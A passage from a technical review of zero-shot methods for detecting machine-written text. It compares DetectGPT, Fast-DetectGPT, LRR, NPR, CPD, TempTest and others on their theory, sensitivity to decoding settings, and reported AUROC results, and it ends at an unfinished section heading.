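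To reduce false accusations, AdaDetectGPT replaces each log probability in Fast-DetectGPT's formula with w(log probability), where w is a function learned from human-written passages. Zhou and colleagues choose w to maximise a lower bound on the share of human texts that fall below the threshold, which only requires solving a set of linear equations. A suitable w can give more weight to the range of probabilities where people and the model differ most. However, the method now needs training text, and a w learned from news articles may suit other kinds of writing less well. The threshold's justification also assumes that the scoring model is the source model, so in the black-box setting it holds only as well as the two models match.

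### Shuffling the text

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, reorder a passage without changing its words. They reason that language models produce text one token at a time without an overall plan, so machine text is consistent from one sentence to the next but fragile when reordered. They expected shuffling to reduce a model's ability to predict a passage more if a machine wrote it than if a human did.

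The program shuffles each passage once, keeping the paragraphs in order. It randomly reorders the sentences within each paragraph. If a paragraph has only one sentence, it shuffles the words and leaves the final punctuation mark in place. A scoring model, GPT-Neo 2.7B by default, then calculates the perplexity of the original and shuffled versions. Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity, and a higher value means less predictable text.

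The program can calculate five features from these two numbers: their sum, difference, ratio, log ratio and percentage change. For each type of writing, La Cava and Tagarelli fitted probability curves to the features of known human and machine texts. The program checks whether each feature of a new passage is more typical of the human or the machine curve, then classifies the passage by majority vote. It can also reject a feature value that is implausible under both curves. La Cava and Tagarelli call the method zero-shot, although they fitted the curves to labelled human and GPT-3 texts from the RAID benchmark.

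The paragraph rule may explain much of the reported difference. The human news articles in the fitting data are single paragraphs averaging 19 sentences, while GPT-3's have nearly ten paragraphs averaging 1.1 sentences each. The program therefore reorders whole sentences in the human articles but scrambles the words in most paragraphs of the machine articles, which does far more damage to any text.

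The results for different types of writing fit this explanation. For news articles, the ratio of shuffled to original perplexity separated GPT-3's texts from human ones almost completely. For scientific abstracts, which both people and GPT-3 had written almost entirely as single paragraphs, the typical ratio did not differ significantly. The sum of the two perplexities still separated the abstracts, but it includes the original perplexity, which is the likelihood baseline in another form. Removing the line breaks from every text before shuffling would test how much of the signal comes from formatting.

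### Shortening the context

Context Perturbation Discrepancy (CPD), from November 2026, leaves the passage unchanged and varies how much of it the scoring model is given. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) score each token twice with the same model, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last k tokens. They set k to 1, so that the second score uses only the token immediately before, after comparing it with 2, 4 and 8 on a development set.

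The difference between the two log probabilities is the gain from the earlier context. Some gain is normal, since a model usually predicts better with more text to go on. CPD therefore subtracts the gain that the model would expect at that position:

deviation = log [p(xₜ) / q(xₜ)] − Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

In this formula, p is the probability with the full context and q is the probability with the short context. The sum over the vocabulary is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

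Suppose there are only two candidates, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 given the full context and 0.6 and 0.4 given the short one. The first candidate gains log(0.8 / 0.6) = 0.29 and the second gains log(0.2 / 0.4) = −0.69. The expected gain is 0.8 × 0.29 − 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.09. The deviation from the expected gain is 0.20 if the first candidate appears in the passage and −0.78 if the second does. The program adds up the deviations over the passage and divides the total by its expected standard deviation, which it calculates exactly. A high score counts as evidence of machine writing.

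CPD's deviation for a token is Fast-DetectGPT's difference minus the same kind of difference calculated with the short context. For the first candidate in the example, this is 0.28 minus 0.08, which gives 0.20 as before. The subtraction removes the part of a token's predictability that comes from the word just before it, such as "York" after "New". In their own tests, Tang and colleagues found that the combination worked better than either part alone.

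The deviation averages zero for text sampled from the scoring model, for the same reason as in Fast-DetectGPT. For text from another source, the average is positive if that source produces tokens with large context gains more often than the scoring model predicts. The formula doesn't guarantee that current language models do this, so it has to be tested.

### Which scores can change on a second run

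A score can change between runs only if the method makes a random choice while scoring the passage. The table covers runs that use the same models without a fixed seed, and it leaves out the tiny numerical differences that can affect any calculation.

| Method | Random choices when scoring a passage | Can the score change? |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | Which words to blank out, and what T5 puts there | Yes |
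| LRR | None | No |
| Gaussian process | The rewrites, and which one to score first | Yes |
| DetectGPT with selective masking | Which unprotected words to mask, and what fills the gaps | Yes |
| Pecola's classifier | None if it reads the unaltered passage | Only after retraining |
| Fast-DetectGPT with sampling | The 10,000 alternatives at each position | Yes, very slightly |
| Fast-DetectGPT, exact version | None | No |
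| AdaDetectGPT | None | Only after relearning w |
| Luminol-AIDetect | The order of the sentences or words | Yes |
| Context Perturbation Discrepancy | None | No |

The change shrinks as the method averages more random draws. With 10,000 alternatives, the standard error of μ̃ is a hundredth of σ̃, so it moves Fast-DetectGPT's score by about 0.01, which is negligible next to the gap of about 3 that Bao and colleagues observed between human and machine text. With 100 rewrites, the corresponding error in DetectGPT's normalised score is about 0.1. Errors in estimating the standard deviation add a little to both figures.

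Luminol-AIDetect shuffles each passage only once, so it doesn't average over several shuffles. Its majority vote doesn't help much, because all the features come from the same shuffle and an unusual ordering affects them together. Averaging the perplexity of several shuffles would make the result more stable, but each additional shuffle would require another model run.

Newer methods aren't always more deterministic. *Training-Free LLM-Generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score called Lastde, which divides the average log probability by a measure of how the token probabilities fluctuate along the passage. Lastde involves no random choices, but its stronger variant, Lastde++, compares the passage's Lastde score with those of 100 alternative sequences sampled in the same way as Fast-DetectGPT's. Adding up separate averages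 for each position, as the exact version of Fast-DetectGPT does, can't replace this sampling because the fluctuation measure depends on groups of neighbouring tokens. With 100 samples, the Lastde++ score has a random error of about 0.1, similar to DetectGPT's.

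## What the theory establishes

Mitchell and colleagues supported their hypothesis about rewriting with measurements on news articles. They also argued mathematically that the perturbation discrepancy approximates the curvature of the model's log probability. Later papers prove error bounds for scores similar to Fast-DetectGPT's. Most of this mathematics concerns text sampled from a known model, and its application to human text relies on assumptions or experiments.

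### The discrepancy as curvature

For a function of one variable, the second derivative measures curvature and is normally negative at the top of a hill. A function of many variables has a table of second derivatives, called the Hessian. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the total curvature over all directions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the discrepancy is proportional to the negative trace of the Hessian of the source model's log probability, taken as a function of the passage.

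Their argument starts with Hutchinson's estimator, which recovers the trace of a matrix A from random vectors z:

tr(A) = E[zᵀAz]

The components of z have to be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. When A is the Hessian H, zᵀHz is the second derivative of f in the direction z. A finite difference approximates it from the value of f at the point x and at a step h to either side:

zᵀHz ≈ [f(x + hz) + f(x − hz) − 2f(x)] / h²

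Mitchell and colleagues set h to 1. If the noise is symmetric, so that z and −z are equally likely, steps in the two directions have the same average effect. The formulas then combine into:

−tr(H) / 2 ≈ f(x) − E[f(x + z)]

The right-hand side has the same form as the perturbation discrepancy, with x + z in place of a T5 rewrite.

For example, take f(x₁, x₂) = −x₁² − 3x₂² at the origin. Its second derivatives are −2 and −6, so the trace is −8. If each component of z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, f(z) is always −4. The difference f(0) − E[f(z)] is therefore 4, which is −1/2 times the trace. The approximation is exact here because f is quadratic.

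### What T5's edits would have to satisfy

The log probability of a passage has no derivatives, because a passage is a sequence of tokens and no text lies halfway between "a long debate" and "a heated debate". Mitchell and colleagues therefore imagine the passage as a point in a "latent semantic space", where small movements correspond to edits that keep the meaning. They suggest thinking of T5 as picking a nearby point and turning it into text. They don't construct this space or show that T5 moves through it in the way the formulas require.

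Each of the formulas' conditions is doubtful for T5's edits:

- **Mean zero.** T5 tends to choose common wordings, so it may move passages in a consistent direction. The discrepancy would then depend on the slope of f as well as its curvature. A function with a constant slope has no curvature, but its discrepancy is not zero if the average movement isn't zero.
- **Symmetry.** Every edit would need an equally likely opposite. There is no obvious opposite to replacing "a long" with "a heated".
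- **Equal variance.** A formulaic passage leaves T5 few plausible fillings, and T5 may often restore the original words. Such a passage moves less than others, so its discrepancy is smaller even if the curvature is the same.
- **Small steps.** The finite difference is reliable only if f is close to quadratic over the distance moved. The function f(x) = −x⁴ has a second derivative of 0 at the origin, but a step of 1 gives a discrepancy of 1. Replacing 15% of a passage's words may be too large a step.

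A negative trace also doesn't imply a peak. If the curvature is −5 in one direction and +2 in another, the trace is −3, but the point is a saddle.

Mitchell and colleagues found that detection improved with larger mask-filling models and was poor with random replacement words. They take this as support for the curvature interpretation, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that more plausible replacements give a cleaner comparison whether or not a smooth space exists.

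Even a complete proof would establish only what the discrepancy measures. The claim that machine text has more negative curvature than human text would still depend on experiments.

### How the mask-filling model affects the average

A short calculation gives the average discrepancy on the source model's own text without any smooth space. It is not from the DetectGPT paper but follows from the paper's definitions. Let p be the distribution of passages sampled from the source model, and let p′ be their distribution after T5 has rewritten them. The average log probability of the originals is −H(p), where H is the entropy of whole passages. The average log probability of the rewrites is −H(p′) − KL(p′ ‖ p), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Subtracting gives:

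average discrepancy = H(p′) − H(p) + KL(p′ ‖ p)

The divergence is never negative, so the average can't be negative if the rewrites are at least as varied as the originals. However, a mask-filling model that tends to produce bland, predictable wording lowers the rewrites' entropy, H(p′), which can cancel or reverse the signal.

Suppose the source model completes "after a … debate" with "long" 60% of the time and "heated" 40% of the time, so H(p) is 0.673. The table compares four mask-filling models on this example.

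| Filling model's choice | H(p′) | KL(p′ ‖ p) | Average discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "long" 60%, "heated" 40% | 0.673 | 0 | 0 |
| "long" 50%, "heated" 50% | 0.693 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| "long" 20%, "heated" 80% | 0.500 | 0.335 | 0.162 |
| "long" every time | 0 | 0.511 | −0.162 |

If the mask-filling model always picks the most likely word, its rewrites are more probable than the original text, so the source model's own output gets a negative discrepancy. If it perfectly imitates the source model, the average discrepancy is zero, because the rewrites have the same distribution as the originals. DetectGPT's hypothesis that machine text has a positive discrepancy therefore depends on T5 differing from the source model in a way that makes its rewrites less probable on average.

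Detection could still work with a perfect imitator if rewriting made human text more probable on average, because human passages would then score below zero. The formula applies to total log probability and to text sampled without truncation. The released code averages log probability over tokens, and T5 can change a passage's length, so the formula holds only approximately for that code.

### Fast-DetectGPT's average on the model's own text

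Fast-DetectGPT's numerator has an expected value of exactly zero on text sampled from the scoring model's unaltered distribution. This holds at every position, whatever text precedes it.

The result also requires the detector to have the same context as the generator, including any prompt. If another source picks the next token with probabilities r(v), the average difference at that position is:

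Σ [r(v) − p(v)] log p(v)

This quantity is positive if the source picks tokens with high probability under the scoring model more often than the scoring model itself would. Tang and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for their context-based score.

Zhou and colleagues checked the full normalised score, with their learned weighting, on text from two language models and three datasets. The scores were distributed close to the predicted bell curve centred on zero. Unaltered sampling by the scoring model therefore can't explain the values near 3 that Bao and colleagues reported for machine text.

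The score adds up differences over many tokens, so the difference at each token can be small. In a 200-token passage, a score of 3 requires the tokens' log probabilities to exceed their expected values by about 0.21 standard deviations on average (3 divided by the square root of 200).

### Why human text can score near zero

Bao and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores of human-written text to how people choose words, and leave a theoretical account to future work. Another explanation may lie in how language models learn.

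Training adjusts a model to make human text as probable as possible. Now suppose someone sharpens or flattens all of a trained model's predictions by replacing each p(v) with p(v)^β, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 1, where the predictions are unchanged, the log probability of a human text changes with β at the rate:

Σⱼ [log p(xⱼ) − Σ p(v) log p(v)]

The numerator of Fast-DetectGPT's score is the rate at which a text's log-likelihood changes as the model's next-token distributions are sharpened. If neither sharpening nor flattening them would improve the trained model's fit to human text, this rate is zero on average for that text. Human text that resembles the training data should therefore score near zero because the model is well calibrated on it, regardless of what the writers intended.

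This result concerns the average over many texts, so individual passages can score well above or below zero. It may fail for unfamiliar kinds of writing, or for models that have had further training as chatbots. In a 200-token passage, a shortfall of 0.1 standard deviations per token gives a score of −1.4. If machine text scores zero on average and the scores for both kinds of text have a standard deviation of 1, this gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.84. Detection is therefore possible without any distortion of the machine text, but only if the scoring model is slightly overconfident about human writing.

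### Decoding as a source of the signal

Programs often change a model's probabilities before drawing a token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens even more probable, and a temperature above 1 does the opposite. The table applies some of these settings to a position where the model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The log probabilities come from the model's original probabilities, as they would in a detector.

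| Decoding | Probabilities used to draw the token | Average log probability | Excess over expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −1.030 | 0 |
| Top 2 only | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | −0.885 | 0.145 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.658, 0.237, 0.105 | −0.911 | 0.119 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.444, 0.316, 0.241 | −1.075 | −0.045 |

With a cut-off, the excess equals the share of probability removed multiplied by the gap between the average log probabilities of the kept and removed tokens. In a real vocabulary this gap can be large, because the removed tokens are very unlikely. As an invented example, if a cut-off removes 5% of the probability at each position, the gap is 8 and the standard deviation per token is 2, then the excess is 0.4 per token. A mild cut-off alone can therefore give a 200-token passage a score of about 2.8.

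The scores that Bao and colleagues published can't show whether Hugging Face's default cut-off of 50 tokens was active. Regenerating the texts with the cut-off explicitly turned off would settle the question.

When Mitchell and colleagues deliberately limited sampling to the 40 most likely tokens in their DetectGPT experiments, the likelihood baseline's average AUROC on news articles rose only from 0.83 to 0.87. This small rise is an indirect clue that the main texts may already have been sampled with a limit of 50, but it could also mean that the limit of 40 removed little probability.

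In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) give more direct evidence that decoding matters. They took 2,000 human texts and their prompts from the RAID benchmark and used Llama-3.2-3B to generate a response to each prompt under 37 decoding settings. They then ran Fast-DetectGPT with that model and its instruction-tuned version.

| Decoding setting | Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC |
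|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.37 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.17 |
| Top 10 tokens | 0.92 |
| Top 50 tokens | 0.87 |
| Top 1,000 tokens | 0.76 |

The pattern fits the decoding explanation. Detection weakens as the cut-off loosens, and the ranking reverses above temperature 1. The zero-average result doesn't strictly apply to this experiment, because the detector used two different models and didn't have the prompts. High temperatures have little practical relevance. At temperature 1.1, the generated texts had an average perplexity of 612, compared with 14 for the human texts, and Dubois and colleagues say the output at such settings is often nonsensical.

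### A test for the trace that decoding leaves

A detector can also look directly for the effect of decoding. *TempTest* (Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall, 2025) does this for temperature sampling. At temperature τ, the program raises each candidate token's probability to the power 1/τ and divides by the sum of these values over all candidates. Because this sum differs from one position to the next, whole passages don't appear in proportion to their original probability raised to the power 1/τ, as they would if the program rescaled only once for the entire text. Kempton and colleagues call this effect local normalization distortion.

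Their score for a passage of T tokens is:

TempTest = (1/T) × [log ε − (1/τ − 1) log P]

Here P is the passage's probability under unaltered sampling, and ε is the product of the sums at all positions. The expression in brackets equals the logarithm of the ratio of P to the passage's probability under temperature sampling. The score is therefore negative exactly when temperature sampling was more likely to produce the passage. Kempton and colleagues derive the same rule from Bayes' theorem by assuming that the two methods are equally likely to be used to generate the text.

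With the three candidates from the earlier table and a temperature of 0.5, the sum is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If the most probable token appears, it contributes log 0.38 − log 0.5 = −0.27, which is evidence for temperature sampling. The second candidate contributes +0.24 and the third +0.64, both evidence for unaltered sampling.

The proof separates two kinds of machine text, but it doesn't show that people write like a model sampling at temperature 1. Kempton and colleagues found by experiment that human scores are closer to those of unaltered sampling, and they say they have no theoretical explanation for this. The finding is consistent with the calibration argument, which also puts human text and unaltered machine text close together. The method extends to top-k sampling, but the signal from top-p sampling is very small.

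### Guarantees for a passage of limited length

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) analyses a test close to Fast-DetectGPT's numerator. The test compares a passage's log-perplexity under a model A with A's average entropy over the same passage, and attributes the passage to A if the two differ by no more than a tolerance t. A difference near zero therefore counts as evidence that A generated the text, which reverses the usual reading of Fast-DetectGPT.

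For a passage of N tokens and a vocabulary of K tokens, Radvand and colleagues prove that the chance of missing text that A did generate is at most:

2 exp[−N × (t / (c log K))²]

This form applies to small t, and c is about 8.16. The limit falls exponentially as the passage gets longer, and the proof allows each token to depend on all the earlier ones. However, the limit is weak for ordinary texts. With 300 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives 1.98, which is useless because a probability never exceeds 1. Lowering the limit to 5% takes about 115,000 tokens, the length of a novel.

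The true error rate may be far lower, because the bound holds for every possible set of next-token probabilities. For example, if the standard deviation is 2 per token, an average difference of 0.5 over 300 tokens is more than four standard errors from zero. The theorem supports the claim that longer texts are generally easier to classify, but this formula doesn't guarantee that a decision about a student's essay is correct.

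Limiting false accusations requires further assumptions. Models and other writers must give each possible token a probability of either zero or at least some fixed minimum. For text from any other source, A's average surprise must also differ from A's own entropy by more than a minimum gap, and t must be less than half that gap. Radvand and colleagues report that their experiments with human text are consistent with this. But if A is well calibrated on human writing, its average surprise is close to its entropy and there may be almost no gap. The guarantee is therefore least likely to apply where A predicts human writing accurately.

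Zhou and colleagues prove different bounds for AdaDetectGPT when the scoring model is the source model. The expected share of missed machine texts is at most the level the user chose, plus error terms that shrink as passages get longer and as the variance of the token scores becomes more stable. The constants in these terms are unspecified, so a user can't calculate a limit for a 200-token passage.

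AdaDetectGPT's expected false-positive rate exceeds that of the best available weighting function by at most an amount that shrinks as the number of training texts grows. This guarantee is only relative to that function, so if even the best function separates human and AI-written text poorly, AdaDetectGPT may still flag many human texts.

The same paper uses an invented language with only two tokens, "yes" and "no", to show how this could happen. Suppose people write "yes" 90% of the time and a model writes it 50% of the time. Counting tokens easily tells the sources apart, but the model gives both tokens the same log probability, so likelihood, Fast-DetectGPT's difference and any function of the log probability carry no information about which source wrote a text. If the model instead writes "yes" 51% of the time, Fast-DetectGPT's difference is slightly higher on average for human text,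 because people write "yes", the model's more likely token, more often than the model does. A suitable weighting function can correct this, but only when the two log probabilities differ.

### A limit on every detector

Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Sadasivan and colleagues that sets an upper limit on any detector's AUROC. The limit depends on the total variation distance between human and machine text, which is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text is in the set and the probability that a machine text is. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if the two sources never produce the same text.

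A limit of this kind follows from the definition. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its recall can exceed its false-positive rate by no more than the distance D. Averaging the highest possible recall over all false-positive rates gives:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + D − D²/2

A total variation distance of 0.1 between the distributions of human and AI text limits any detector's AUROC to about 0.60, and a distance of 0.5 limits it to about 0.88. At a 1% false-positive rate, a distance of 0.3 limits recall to 31%. If language models imitated human writing exactly, detection from the text alone would be impossible.

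Mitchell and colleagues don't dispute the theorem, but they reply that larger and more capable models aren't necessarily closer to human text in this sense, citing DetectGPT's good results on the largest public models of the time. By the inequality, DetectGPT's average AUROC of 0.83 on text from two models with 175 billion parameters implies a distance of at least about 0.42, apart from sampling error. Mitchell and colleagues add that training with human feedback, which doesn't aim to reproduce human text, may further weaken the link between capability and similarity.

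The distance also depends on how a program samples from the model. Top-k sampling or a low temperature can keep the output distinguishable from human writing even if the model's own probabilities are very accurate. Lengthening a passage usually increases the distance and can't reduce it, because a detector can always ignore the extra words.

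## The authors' own experiments: how far perturbation beats likelihood

The theory does not settle whether rewriting a passage detects machine text better than measuring its likelihood alone. The researchers who proposed the methods reported the first measurements in 2023 and 2024. Most of their experiments used the white-box form of the usual test, in which the source model scores the texts.

This design can show that a signal exists when the detector has the source model, but not how well a method works on text from an unknown model or from a chatbot trained to follow instructions. This limit matters because Bao and colleagues found that the likelihood baseline beat DetectGPT on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

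### DetectGPT against the simple scores

Mitchell and colleagues used five source models, from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion), and 500 samples for each combination of model and dataset. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models.

| Method | News (XSum) | Wikipedia (SQuAD) | Stories (WritingPrompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
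| Likelihood | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Log-rank | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| DetectGPT | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

DetectGPT had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception was GPT-NeoX's stories, where DetectGPT scored 0.93 and the log-rank baseline scored 0.95. DetectGPT's largest lead was on GPT-NeoX's news articles, 0.95 against 0.81, which is the result quoted in the paper's abstract.

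The size of the advantage depends on the baseline. On news, DetectGPT leads likelihood by 0.14 but log-rank by only 0.10. Log-rank beat likelihood in all 15 combinations, so it is the fairer comparison wherever the detector has access to the model's full list of predictions, which some commercial services don't provide.

DetectGPT's lead depends even more on the kind of text. On stories, DetectGPT beats log-rank by just 0.01, partly because the simple scores leave little room for improvement. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that machine-written fiction is noticeably generic and therefore easy to detect. But DetectGPT also removes a smaller share of log-rank's shortfall from a perfect score on stories, roughly a quarter, compared with about 40% on Wikipedia text and about three-quarters on news.

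The researchers also tested masked spans of two, five and ten words on a separate set of XSum news articles to choose the span length, then used two words everywhere. This may have slightly favoured the results on news.

### Two models with 175 billion parameters

Mitchell and colleagues ran a smaller test on OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 Jumbo, with 150 examples per dataset. They replaced the Wikipedia text with PubMedQA, which contains experts' answers to biomedical questions.

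| Dataset | GPT-3: likelihood | GPT-3: DetectGPT | Jurassic-2: likelihood | Jurassic-2: DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| XSum | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| WritingPrompts | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

DetectGPT averaged 0.83 and likelihood 0.69. Most of the difference came from Jurassic-2, where DetectGPT led by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.09 for GPT-3. On GPT-3's stories, likelihood scored slightly higher.

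The test has no log-rank baseline because neither company's service returned the full predictions. Log-rank was the strongest simple score in the main experiments, so the lead of 0.14 probably overstates the benefit of rewriting.

A RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output averaged 0.82 on the same texts, close to DetectGPT's average. The classifier did better on news and worse on biomedical answers, which were further from its training data.

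### DetectLLM: most of the accuracy without rewriting

Su and colleagues added two Meta models, OPT-13B and Llama-13B, to the original five. They used 300 pairs of texts per combination and 50 rewrites per passage. In their abstract, they report that LRR and NPR improve on the state of the art by 3.9 and 1.75 AUROC points respectively, where a point is 0.01.

NPR beats DetectGPT by 1.75 points. LRR beats log-rank, the best earlier score that needs no rewrites, by 3.9 points, but LRR's average is slightly below DetectGPT's.

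| Method | Uses rewrites? | News | Wikipedia | Stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | No | 0.808 | 0.762 | 0.930 | 0.833 |
| Log-rank | No | 0.838 | 0.809 | 0.950 | 0.866 |
| LRR | No | 0.860 | 0.892 | 0.963 | 0.905 |
| DetectGPT | Yes | 0.928 | 0.849 | 0.949 | 0.909 |
| NPR | Yes | 0.937 | 0.870 | 0.972 | 0.926 |

LRR and DetectGPT are only 0.004 apart on average, but they do well on different texts. DetectGPT won on news for all seven models. LRR won in seven of the 14 other combinations, always on text from models with at least six billion parameters. On stories, even log-rank had a slightly higher average than DetectGPT.

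LRR is also much faster than DetectGPT. With GPT-2, LRR scored a passage in about 0.12 seconds, while DetectGPT took about 8 seconds. Su and colleagues recommend LRR without hesitation for anyone who can't run large mask-filling models.

### Fast-DetectGPT: the best score in the table uses no rewriting

Bao and colleagues reused the original five models and three datasets, with 500 machine texts per combination and 100 rewrites for DetectGPT and NPR.

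| Method | Uses rewrites? | News | Wikipedia | Stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | No | 0.831 | 0.828 | 0.945 | 0.868 |
| Log-rank | No | 0.861 | 0.875 | 0.962 | 0.899 |
| LRR | No | 0.881 | 0.936 | 0.973 | 0.930 |
| DetectGPT | Yes | 0.969 | 0.919 | 0.978 | 0.955 |
| NPR | Yes | 0.968 | 0.938 | 0.988 | 0.965 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | No | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.989 |

For likelihood, log-rank and DetectGPT, these averages on each dataset are within about 0.01 of those Mitchell and colleagues reported. But DetectGPT now beats log-rank on GPT-NeoX's stories, by 0.952 to 0.945, reversing the original result. A difference of one or two hundredths for a single model and dataset is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

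On average, LRR closes about 70% of the gap between likelihood and DetectGPT. It outperforms DetectGPT on Wikipedia text but closes only about a third of the gap on news. The original news result is therefore the best evidence in these tables that rewriting adds something a simple statistic misses.

Fast-DetectGPT's results weaken even that case for perturbation. The method beat DetectGPT in 14 of the 15 combinations, losing only on GPT-Neo's news articles, by 0.003. It used only the scoring model's predictions for the unaltered passage, while DetectGPT used 100 rewrites.

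The gain comes mainly from combining two scores. Likelihood alone averaged 0.868 and entropy alone 0.505, which is close to guessing. Their sum, divided by the expected spread, reached 0.989, though the division added only about 0.002.

Bao and colleagues found that adding entropy, which corrects for how hard each token is to predict, cut the standard deviation of the token scores from 2.19 to 1.63 in news articles written by ChatGPT.

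Fast-DetectGPT raised the average AUROC from DetectGPT's 0.955 to 0.989, an increase of 0.033 when calculated from the unrounded scores. The paper's reported improvement of about 75% is the share of the gap between DetectGPT's score and a perfect score that Fast-DetectGPT closed.

### Llama: a known source model isn't always enough

Both later papers tested models from Meta's Llama family and found that white-box access doesn't guarantee detection. On Wikipedia text from Llama-13B, Su and colleagues measured 0.43 for likelihood, 0.47 for DetectGPT and 0.49 for NPR, all slightly worse than guessing, while LRR reached 0.69.

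Bao and colleagues found much the same. On Wikipedia text generated by Llama-13B and Llama 2, DetectGPT scored 0.52 and 0.55, while Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.87 and 0.88. On the two models' stories, DetectGPT scored 0.86 and 0.84, below likelihood's 0.87 for both. DetectGPT clearly beat likelihood and log-rank only on news.

One possible cause is that Llama's training data included Wikipedia. A model trained on a human-written paragraph may assign its exact wording a high probability, causing both likelihood and DetectGPT to misclassify the paragraph as machine-written. GPT-2's training data excluded Wikipedia, and DetectGPT scored 0.99 on GPT-2's Wikipedia-style text. The models also differ in size and in other training data, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. Testing the same models on paragraphs written after their training would be more informative.

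### Sampling settings can reverse the order

The main experiments sampled text at temperature 1. Mitchell and colleagues repeated theirs with top-k sampling, keeping the 40 most probable tokens, and with top-p sampling, with p set to 0.96. The table shows DetectGPT's average lead over log-rank.

| Sampling | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiments | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Top-k, 40 tokens | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
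| Top-p, 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Both settings directly help scores based on probability or rank. DetectGPT was already close to 1 on news, so it had less room to improve. With top-p sampling, log-rank beat DetectGPT by 0.98 to 0.93 on GPT-NeoX's stories.

Su and colleagues found a larger shift in a test with four models, including Llama-13B. With top-p sampling, log-rank overtook DetectGPT on Wikipedia text (0.855 against 0.840) and stories (0.974 against 0.942), while DetectGPT stayed ahead on news.

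Lowering the temperature has a stronger effect. Su and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Temperature | Likelihood | Log-rank | LRR | DetectGPT | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.815 | 0.848 | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.909 |
| 0.95 | 0.862 | 0.889 | 0.920 | 0.900 | 0.920 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.923 | 0.945 | 0.903 | 0.929 |
| 0.7 | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.903 | 0.956 |
| 0.5 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.861 | 0.958 |

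Log-rank has overtaken DetectGPT by temperature 0.9, and plain likelihood is well ahead of it at 0.7. Bao and colleagues found the same reversal at 0.8, where likelihood averaged 0.978, log-rank 0.988 and DetectGPT 0.965. Fast-DetectGPT scored above 0.999.

It's less clear why DetectGPT gets worse at a temperature of 0.5. T5 may restore the original words more often in such predictable text. Rewriting beats likelihood over only part of the range of temperatures people use.

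### Newer versions of the same comparison

In 2025, Zhou and colleagues ran the white-box test on the same five models with a harder design. They gave each model the first 120 tokens of the human text instead of 30, so much more of each machine passage was human writing. These are averages over the five models:

| Method | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.617 | 0.660 | 0.704 |
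| Log-rank | 0.641 | 0.689 | 0.725 |
| LRR | 0.675 | 0.736 | 0.758 |
| DetectGPT | 0.776 | 0.766 | 0.799 |
| NPR | 0.783 | 0.784 | 0.826 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.801 | 0.857 | 0.889 |

Every method does far worse, but DetectGPT beats likelihood and log-rank in all 15 combinations. Its lead over log-rank on stories is 0.07, up from 0.01 in the original experiments. This supports the view that the original lead was small because the simple methods already scored near the maximum on stories.

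The averages for DetectGPT, NPR and LRR in this table are calculated from the paper's individual results, because its printed averages don't match them. For example, it prints 0.605 for DetectGPT on Wikipedia text, although the lowest of the five individual values is 0.638. A reader of only the printed averages would wrongly conclude that DetectGPT did worse than likelihood.

*On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* reports results much less favourable to DetectGPT. It covers 12 source models and the three original datasets, with 150 human texts from each. DetectGPT averaged 0.807, below likelihood at 0.825 and log-rank at 0.861, and log-rank beat it for all 12 models. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.979.

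Newer source models explain only part of this. For GPT-2, the log-rank result barely changes in Bao and colleagues' tests, from 0.942 to 0.939, but DetectGPT's falls from 0.992 to 0.934. GPT-Neo shows the same pattern. If the texts had been harder to detect, log-rank's score should have fallen too. The more likely explanation is a difference in how the researchers ran DetectGPT, since a weaker mask-filling model or fewer rewrites would lower its score without changing log-rank's.

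The 2026 paper also proposes a score that averages the log probabilities of a passage's least probable tokens and combines that average with the entropy at those positions. This score reached 0.973 without rewriting the passage or sampling alternative tokens. A variant that also samples alternative tokens, as Fast-DetectGPT does, achieved the best result, 0.991.

### Missing error bars

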